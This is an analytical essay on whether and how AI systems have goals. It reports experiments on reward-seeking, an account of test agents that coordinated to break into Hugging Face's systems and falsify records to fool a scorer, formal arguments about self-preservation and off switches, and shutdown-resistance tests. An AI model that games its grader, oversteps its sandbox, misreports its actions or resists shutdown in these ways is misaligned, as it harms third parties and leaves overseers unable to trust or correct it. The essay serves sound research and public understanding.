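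Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, didn't significantly change how well the model did. So it wasn't relying on a simple habit like running to the right, as the CoinRun agent did. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But in mazes without a door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with making progress in games.

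They then trained *probes*, small separate networks that predict a particular fact from a model's internal activity. The results suggest that the model stores an approximate map of the grid. Using the activity from just before the model began to reason, one probe correctly identified what was in a square about 70 per cent of the time. Even on the largest grids, it placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, but it was much worse at locating walls.

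This map lets researchers judge the model's mistakes by its own apparent beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the map the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The figure is suggestive, but some matches would happen by chance, because two of the four possible moves are often equally good in an open maze. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better overall (87 per cent) than the recovered map (83 per cent). The researchers attribute this to the blurring, since the probe had to pick a single square for the goal. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but also made it easier for a move to count as correct.

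Another probe tested for plans. It predicted the model's next move correctly 66 per cent of the time from activity after reasoning, compared with 42 per cent from activity before. It predicted five moves in a row better from activity before reasoning, but still got all five right only 7 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. The map also became harder to read after reasoning. The model's activity seems to shift from representing the layout of the maze to representing the next step.

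A represented goal must help select actions as well as stand for an outcome. A network can store information it never uses, so being able to read the goal's position from it does not show that the position affects its actions. A more direct test is to change the stored position and see whether the model heads somewhere else. The researchers tried this by replacing some of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the goal or the agent was in a different place.

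Replacing the activity in a single layer, at the points where the probes had decoded the map, had no effect. The model's moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer, either while the model was reading the maze or just before it gave its move. Changing every layer while the model reads the maze is much like giving it a different maze. The model clearly has a behavioural goal on this task, and there is reasonable evidence that it represents where the goal square is, but the evidence that this representation guides its moves is still weak.

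### Reward-seeking at different stages of training

In the maze experiment, the researchers looked for a goal they had put in the prompt. Finding a goal that emerged in training is harder. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for *reward-seeking*, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model that is trying to do what they want.

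To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They took two copies of a model and trained them further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of them described an AI acting on this information, so the model couldn't just imitate what it read. If $R$ is how often a copy writes in style $f$, the gap between the copies is

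$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users prefer not-}f) - R(\text{grader prefers not-}f,\ \text{users prefer } f).$$

A positive gap means the model favours the grader's preferences over users' preferences. Setting the two in conflict matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users like whatever the grader likes. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise the test and behave as it thought the testers wanted.

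The researchers first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks, the model trained to please users seemed to favour the grader slightly.

They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Conflicts between users, leadership and an invented EU law changed the results much less, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

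The researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
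| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern. The method also detected a difference in models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them on coding tasks. On short programming problems, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15.

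These results are good evidence that pleasing the grader had become a behavioural goal of the late o3 checkpoint, at least on these tasks. They also suggest that the model represented the grader in some way, since otherwise new beliefs about the grader could hardly have changed its behaviour so much. The experiment doesn't show where or how it did so, or whether the model sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The evidence comes from one training run, and the released version of o3 had safety training that these checkpoints lacked.

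None of these methods, from the formula for agents and devices to the invented documents, measures whether a model feels anything. A model that craved approval would produce the same gap as one that felt nothing, if both made the same choices.

### The comparison with talking apes

Research on AI goals may repeat the mistakes of attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute compares that work with studies of AI scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people didn't intend. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a strong theory. In the best-known case, the psychologist Herbert Terrace first thought that a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky was signing sentences, but he later found from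 video recordings that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did.

A transcript of an AI system plotting can mislead in the same way if the prompt suggested the plot. Højmark and colleagues print a transcript in which the late checkpoint recalls that the company's leadership objects to broken commitments, reasons that the grader will only run the tests, and breaks its promise. They say they chose it for illustration. The figures of 87 and 9 per cent are much better evidence because they compare the same checkpoint under opposite conditions.

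The complaint about theory is harder to answer. Summerfield and colleagues want researchers to be clearer about what they are looking for, and current measures of goal pursuit differ a good deal. For example, a model could use its full abilities to build block towers and still ignore a grader's preferences.

### Inferring beliefs and goals together

Even a well-controlled experiment may leave a model's goal uncertain if nobody knows what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, say that knowing any two of beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Biologists usually have a good idea of what an animal wants, such as food or safety, so they can infer its beliefs from its actions. A hungry dog that walks past a sausage probably hasn't noticed it. With a language model, both the beliefs and the desires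 are uncertain.

In the maze example, the model may have pursued the useless key because it was attracted to keys, or because it wanted only to reach the goal and wrongly believed that a locked door was in the way. The same moves fit both explanations. Probes could help decide between them by showing whether the model's map contained a door, but only if they detect the beliefs that the model acts on.

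A language model's beliefs also change with its prompt much more easily than a person's or an animal's do. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini that it wasn't. They think the prompt had changed what Gemini believed about itself, and that its false answers were therefore not lies. When a prompt instead made it a Secret Service agent hiding a security breach from the president, Gemini wrote its reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and tone of voice. With prompts like this, it nearly always dropped the character when told to stop role-playing. Researchers who count every such reply as deception may therefore be mistaking role-play for lying.

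Smith and colleagues also warn that training on invented documents does not always implant the intended belief, especially if it is implausible. Højmark and colleagues found that on some tasks their models rarely recalled the documents' contents. A small gap may therefore mean that the belief didn't take hold, rather than that the model is indifferent to the grader. A gap of 78 points is harder to explain this way.

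Beliefs are hard to separate from goals in people as well as machines, because we have to infer both together. We manage with people because they act in many situations, and an explanation that fits one situation often fails in the next. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents may be easier to study than chatbots for a similar reason. Researchers can compare a chatbot's statements only with each other, and when two conflict, it is unclear which one the chatbot believes. With an agent, they can also compare what it says with what it does.

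### Whether the goal belongs to the model or a character

A goal may also belong to a character the model is playing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and his co-authors, distinguishes the *simulator*, which is the language model and the procedure for generating text from it, from the *simulacra*, the characters it produces. A character can be greedy or kind, but they argue that the simulator does not play characters to serve goals of its own. They describe a chatbot as "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters.

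In some experiments, the goals a model shows may belong to a character it is playing. In one widely used test, a model plays a stock-trading program called Alpha, receives an illegal tip, and has a chance to lie to its boss about using it. If it lies, the wish to hide the trade may be Alpha's, and the model may have no such wish when it is helping someone with homework.

The role-play view fits the changes in o3 less well. The late checkpoint favoured the grader on many tasks with different instructions, and this tendency grew during training even though no one had assigned the model a grader-pleasing character. A defender of the view could reply that training changed the character the model plays by default. This has some support in the transcripts, where the late checkpoint reasons about what it should do as ChatGPT to score well.

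These two descriptions may differ less than they seem. If the same goal appears when the model plays a trader, a tutor or a programmer, attributing it to the model gives better predictions, even if it began as a trait of the default character. Testing this requires many more roles and longer tasks than experiments have used so far.

Whether an AI system really acts for itself or merely plays an agent that does may matter very little to the people it affects, since an email it sends reaches its recipient either way. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* acknowledges that this difference begins to look "a little moot" once a character can send emails or use other tools.

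## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: what the AI agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents took part, and they left a very large written record of what they were doing and why. That record makes the incident a good test of whether ascribing goals to AI systems explains anything that describing their design does not. Words such as "believed" and "hoped" below describe what the agents wrote and how they acted.

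### Impossible tasks and a message board

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure skill at attacking software. In each task, an agent has to exploit one specified flaw in a practice program and prove it by submitting a secret string called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any model. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

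OpenAI resumed these tests on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a note on an internal service, asking other agents for ideas. They replied, and the service became a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

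About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew rapidly on 11 July and wound down on 13 July. Roughly 95 per cent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and disclosed the incident on 21 July.

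Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. One noted this, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

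### Why the agents did not need an answer key

The agents' messages and reasoning show that they already had a way to produce the answers. Early accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, assumed the agents were stealing an answer key, and OpenAI's technical report still describes them as looking for solutions online. This was a natural assumption, since Hugging Face hosts datasets related to security benchmarks.

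Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so any of them could produce the correct flag without solving its task. They held back because they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts, the records of their actions, and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. They described agents that had already seen their flags as "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would find the evidence. But OpenAI used no such scorer, and an agent could have passed by submitting its flag.

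Most of the agents therefore seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. Each participant could have several motives.

| Motive for joining the attack | Participants out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
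| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of the agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30 per cent were mainly after solutions or records. The investigators had little time to check these classifications, and the two motives overlap because a record of another attempt might reveal how the scorer had judged it. What the agents already knew is better evidence of their motives, because an agent that can produce the correct flag, and is confident that no legitimate solution exists, has little use for an answer key.

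One expert interviewed in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's model didn't go rogue when it hacked into Hugging Face* compared the models to a dog told to fetch a ball while the garden gate is open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. The comparison fits the early account better than the corrected one, in which the agents already had an answer but broke into Hugging Face because they thought the judge would reject it.

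### A story about civilisations

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told the story in his essay "The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations". Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) mentions that he nicknamed individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, objects to phrases such as "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves", and agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that Patel makes the agents sound too human.

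In the records, one agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the board. The agents set up personal mailboxes and a system for vetoing one another's plans, and they began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but might help the others. In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) wrote that this "kind of selflessness" made them a scary foe.

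If the agents were loyal to a community, some of them should have given up good prospects for it as well as bad ones. The evidence is mixed. Recruiters for the risky experiments looked for agents with little computing budget left, and pointed out to poisoned agents that they had nothing to lose. One agent with a very large budget agreed to end its run early, but only after others had pressed it and it had reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." The agent that first proposed a way for finished agents to send back information about the scorer abandoned its own attempt because the attempt might spoil its score. But many agents shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some developed tools for other agents' tasks.

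Training explains some of this helpfulness. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and later found that training had sometimes rewarded it for cooperating through improvised channels. Eryk Salvaggio points out in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that 1,200 agents are one model run 1,200 times, although here a second model accounted for about 5 per cent. One trained tendency could therefore appear in hundreds of agents without any of them persuading the rest. But the investigators think that communicating helped the agents reach several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

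Patel's description suggests that agents able to communicate will pool their discoveries and attempt more ambitious projects, and that controlling and monitoring the channels between them would help. Both the prediction and the remedy require only that the agents have behavioural goals. If Patel meant the giddiness literally, the agents would also need to have feelings, and excited phrases in a transcript are little evidence of that.

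### A false belief about the grader

The philosopher Raphaël Millière takes the intentional stance towards the agents, describing them as trying to get a passing grade and believing that a strict grader would examine how they had earned it. He argues that this description yields the testable claim that the agents would have stopped if they had known the truth about the grader.

The claim depends on both the goal and the belief. An agent that wants to pass and knows that the grader checks only the flag will submit the flag. If it falsely believes that the grader checks more than the flag, it has a reason to spend days studying the grader instead. This explains why the agents kept working when they could already produce the correct answers, the most puzzling fact about the incident.

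The description also fits some smaller details. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions, but in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues examined, they nearly always did so to fool the automated scorer and very rarely to fool people. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when other agents found no connection. One would expect this if breaking into Hugging Face was only an instrumental goal.

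A direct test of Millière's prediction would repeat the evaluation in a properly isolated environment and tell half the agents, truthfully, that the grader checks only the flag. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the research model, and OpenAI stopped running it on 25 July. The prediction is probably right about many of the agents, but some had broader motives. One agent that became a leader of the attack reasoned that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem", so learning the truth about the grader might not have stopped it.

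The remedy would be to tell agents accurately how the grader works and to remove impossible tasks. This would help, but an agent still has its goal after one of its beliefs is corrected. In May, during training, an agent with a spreadsheet task could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into an internal service to reach them. OpenAI did not mention any mistaken belief about a grader in its account of that case.

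Millière's prediction requires the agents to have a behavioural goal, but not to feel anything or have a purpose of their own. There is also some reason to ascribe a represented goal to them, because they wrote about the pass they were seeking and chose actions that made sense given what they wrote. They knew that their instructions allowed only the specified flaw, and they worked hard to get round that restriction, so they were pursuing the grade rather than the task as OpenAI had set it.

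### Human decisions

Salvaggio blames OpenAI's decisions. He says the company removed the safeguards, set impossible tasks, and left a route to the internet through a service the agents needed. He also says the agents had no way to quit, which is an overstatement because an agent could end its run by submitting an answer. A September 2026 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* likewise blamed human decisions rather than "rogue AI".

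OpenAI's report further supports this account. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward for doing so. Unauthorised probing of this kind became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in an earlier ExploitGym run. These agents were already using an internal service as a message board. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run.

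This description can also be used to make predictions. If the conditions engineers set largely control the behaviour, changing those conditions should reduce it. OpenAI tested this in a new evaluation based on ExploitGym and found that adding the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

The remedies are better containment, better monitoring and holding OpenAI responsible. In Scientific American, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn advises developers, "You have to be able to contain it." A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that inquiries focused on the models' behaviour could end up helping OpenAI build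 its defence.

Some critics go further and reject intentional language altogether. Daniel Hulme, who runs the AI safety company Conscium, told Live Science, "Models don't have intent; humans have the intent". But nobody at OpenAI intended an attack on Hugging Face, so human intentions alone do not explain why the agents chose that target. Salvaggio (2026) is more moderate in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*. He calls "what is the model trying to do" a useful question and objects to people who treat it as the only one worth asking.

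The design of the models and the test explains why the agents looked for shortcuts and how they could leave their test environment, but not why they kept looking after finding a shortcut that would have worked. Their false belief about the grader explains that, so Salvaggio's account and Millière's are compatible. We can hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the agents had goals, just as someone who leaves a gate open can be responsible for what a dog does, whatever the dog was after.

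### What the records leave open

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. Some of the agents under investigation had run on the same model. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and accepting the agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had lied. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to fool the scorer. The false entries the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtler ones would have been harder to detect.

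Even accurate transcripts would leave the agents' goals partly uncertain. Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, cautions against treating a model's written reasoning as a transparent record of its computation. An agent might write that it needs to understand the scorer while processes not mentioned in the text also help select its actions.

The records also can't show whether the agents sought a passing grade for its own sake. Astral Codex Ten suggests that training on task success can produce goals at several levels: succeeding at the present task, repeating the kinds of action that worked before, and gaining generally useful abilities. The attack is consistent with all three. Determining which goals the agents had would require experiments on the model or a closer study of its training, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover training.

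At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down before they could submit their answers, so nobody knows whether those agents would have stopped on their own once they were confident of a pass.

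## How self-preservation can follow from a goal without a desire to live

A machine that can't finish its task after somebody switches it off has a reason to stay on, whatever it feels. Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch a cup of coffee. It succeeds with probability 0.9 if it keeps running, but there is a probability of 0.2 that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is

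$$0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72.$$

The robot could instead spend a minute disabling the switch. Nobody could then interrupt it, but the delay would make it less likely to reach the café before closing time, so it would succeed with probability 0.88. A robot that maximises its chance of fetching the coffee will therefore disable the switch.

Nothing in this calculation represents fear or a wish to go on living. The switch matters only because, like a locked door, it could keep the robot from delivering the coffee. Whether the robot should disable it depends on the numbers. If the chance of an interruption were 0.01, leaving the switch alone would give 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, and disabling it would not be worth the minute it takes. Once the coffee is on the table, the robot has no reason to stay on.

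The calculation requires the robot to represent the switch and what happens when someone presses it. An ordinary chess program considers only moves on the board, so it doesn't protect its power supply. The robot needs no purpose of its own, since the person who wanted coffee set the goal.

### Goals that serve other goals

Fetching coffee is the robot's *final goal*, which it pursues for its own sake. Staying on is an *instrumental goal*, which it pursues because staying on helps it fetch coffee. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any final goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve their own abilities and keep their goals from changing. He called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant only that they will be present unless something counteracts them, so the term does not imply a desire.

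*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites Omohundro's argument and a shorter version by co-author Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". It stresses that the incentive for self-preservation does not come from a built-in instinct. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, gave a more extreme example about resources, in which a machine turns the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI systems that helped to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 did not need resources on that scale. Acquiring extra resources is worthwhile only if they help achieve the goal more than the effort of getting them hinders it.

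The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the general thesis in its usual form in 2012 and called it *instrumental convergence*. He argued that certain means would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, separates the claim that a means would help from the claim that agents will pursue it. For example, a large sum of stolen money would help most people achieve their goals, but few people steal large sums.

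A second goal can break the link between the two claims. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's final goals and conflict with others. Suppose the coffee robot's designers also subtract 0.2 from its score whenever it overrides the people around it. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.88 − 0.2 = 0.68, less than the 0.72 for leaving it alone, so the robot doesn't disable it.

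Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further premises about which goals an agent has and how much weight each carries. It needs even stronger premises to show that an agent would resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause a catastrophe for humanity, since a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. He is right that the thesis alone doesn't establish this. But a competing consideration may also carry too little weight to prevent resistance. With a penalty of 0.1, disabling the switch would still have been worth 0.78 to the robot, and it would have disabled it.

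The drive to keep one's goals unchanged is harder to defend than the drive to stay on. In the usual illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he knows he would then kill them. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require this kind of goal preservation. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This seems right about someone whose goals drift, but it is less convincing about a machine that uses its present goal to compare possible futures. While the coffee robot still had the goal of fetching coffee, it would give a low score to a future in which someone reprograms it to make tea.

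### What the theorem on optimal policies proves

Bostrom's phrase "a wide range of final goals" is imprecise. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with a way of counting goals. Co-author Rohin Shah had pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A result about utility or reward therefore tells us little unless it concerns what *most* such functions favour.

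Their theorem applies to an agent in an environment with a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and an *optimal policy* is a rule for choosing actions that does as well as possible by those numbers. The result about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so a reward they collect only once does not affect that average.

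Suppose an agent can end up permanently in any of four states, one of which is being off. The rewards for these states are 10, 5, 2 and 0 in some order, which gives 24 possible arrangements. Being off has the highest reward in six of them. In the other 18, an optimal policy keeps the agent on and takes it to another state. With 1,000 such states, being off would be best in only one of every thousand arrangements.

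Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. For any set of rewards, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour ending up elsewhere as favour staying in any one particular state. An agent can pass through most states, but it can't leave the off state, so it can only end up elsewhere by never entering it. In Pac-Man, for example, moving towards a nearby ghost ends the game, while moving away leaves thousands of other final states within reach. For most reward functions, the optimal policy avoids the ghost, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

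"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines an agent's power in a state as, roughly, the average over many reward functions of the best result it could get from there. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. By this definition, an agent that stays on is seeking power, though it need not want power.

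The theorem has limits. It covers only optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems, even superhuman ones, rarely have optimal policies in complicated environments, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. "Most" here counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately and could attach a high one to stopping when asked. The suggestion that such agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense is a conjecture, not part of the proof. The theorem also concerns reward rather than goals, and Turner later emphasised that a system need not pursue the reward that trained it.

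In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to extend the reasoning to trained agents. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced optimal behaviour in training. Training then doesn't limit the rewards of states the agent has never visited. If one learnable function favours shutdown in a new situation, swapping two of its rewards produces another that favours staying on. There is one more such function for each additional state in which the agent could stay on.

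Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work this way. Someone who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and a trained AI system can likewise apply what it has learned about theft to a new kind of snake. This is a good objection to treating all the reward functions as equally likely, but it doesn't show that a system will generalise as its developers hoped. The CoinRun agent, for example, applied what it had learned to new levels but ran past the coin.

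### Desires chosen at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also considers an agent whose goals nobody knows, but he reaches a more modest conclusion. He imagines an agent called Sia, whose desires are selected at random, and finds that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that give her more options later.

The first bias can be small. Suppose Sia has three options. Two have guaranteed outcomes, and the third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. If the value of each outcome to her is a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is worth the average of two such numbers, which is less likely to be very high than a single number is. The coin toss is her best option about 29 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if there were no bias.

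The first and third biases can conflict. A robot that stays on keeps more options open, but its future is harder to predict than that of a robot in a cupboard. When a reader asked about a similar conflict, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would outweigh the other in that decision. He thinks these biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's further conclusion that creating a superintelligent machine would by default end in existential catastrophe.

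Gallow expects critics to object that, when he assigns probabilities to Sia's desires, he treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others. Someone who wants coffee in a white cup, for example, usually wants it nearly as much in a blue one. He asks critics which distribution they would use instead, a fair question because nobody has a well-supported answer for the goals that training produces. The coffee calculation avoids this problem because it starts from a known goal. Gallow's argument therefore weakens predictions about machines with unknown goals much more than predictions about a machine whose task we know.

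*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* finds a gap earlier in Bostrom's argument. The claim that survival promotes most goals requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and the paper argues that neither of the two kinds of account it examines supports the dangerous conclusion. Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that people have used the term so loosely that it may never have produced any meaningful predictions. Arepo also criticises its use to explain the attack on Hugging Face.

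The charge of vagueness is fair when the thesis refers only to "a wide range" of goals. An AI system that accepts shutdown doesn't refute the thesis, because the system's goals may lie outside that range. But we can use the same reasoning to make predictions once we specify a goal, and the Hugging Face agents provide some evidence for those predictions. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said afterwards that the agents worked hard to get better internet infrastructure because it might be generally useful, often without a specific plan for using it to cheat. But they didn't cling to survival. The agent that gave up a large computing budget to end its run early had little to lose if it valued running only as a means to a passing grade, whereas an agent that feared shutdown would have had a reason to refuse.

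### The off-switch game

The coffee robot treats the person at the switch as a hazard. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that tries to do what that person wants but isn't sure what that is. In their *off-switch game*, the robot can act without permission, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person switch it off.

Suppose a tidying robot is about to throw away a pile of papers. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner being glad, in which case throwing them away is worth +10, and a probability of 0.4 to the owner needing them, in which case throwing them away is worth −20. The owner knows which is true and will press the robot's off switch only if the papers are needed.

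| Robot's choice | Owner would be glad (0.6) | Owner needs the papers (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw them away without asking | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and leave the switch alone | +10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot does best by deferring, because the owner's decision gives it information that it lacks. If $U$ is the value of the action to the owner, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

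$$\Delta = \min\{\mathbb{E}[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\;\; \mathbb{E}[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\}.$$

Here the two terms are 6 and 8, so the advantage is 6. With a perfectly rational owner, $\Delta$ is positive whenever the robot thinks both a good and a bad result are possible. A robot that was 99 per cent sure the papers were rubbish would still expect 9.9 from deferring and 9.7 from acting alone.

This robot has no desire to be off, just as the coffee robot has no desire to live. It leaves the switch alone because a press would be evidence that its plan was bad. If the switch worked at random, a press would be no evidence about the plan, and deferring would never improve on the better of the other two choices.

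The advantage of deferring can disappear when people make mistakes. Suppose the owner wrongly presses the switch 5 per cent of the time when the papers are rubbish. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure, deferring now has an expected value of about 9.4, which is less than that of acting alone. For the less certain robot, deferring has an expected value of 5.7 and is still the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

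Later work generalized the model. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows the robot to have any beliefs and the human to make any pattern of errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the human send messages about their preferences, and again finds that a robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

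Designers can't solve the problem simply by making robots less certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that too much uncertainty about the objective makes a robot less useful, and the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the robot in their model can learn about the objective only through the off switch. If it could learn what its owner wants another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The model also assumes that the robot aims to serve its owner, and training may not produce such a robot.

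Another approach, which uses the incomplete preferences that Thornley defends, is to remove the preference for running longer. The agent prefers one future to another only if both last equally long. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to delay the end of the game. Thorstad reports that the agents collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but were about as likely to end up with a short game as a long one.

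Thorstad objects that this lowers performance. An ordinary agent would press the button to reach more coins, whereas these agents pass up the extra coins about half the time, however many there are. In a useful machine, that could be a serious loss of performance. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can pursue a goal competently without trying to keep itself running, at least in a very simple world.

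### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues also tested whether language models avoid shutdown. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models tested (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all since overtaken by newer models) resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

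When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they explained that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task. It fell to 2 per cent only when they said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

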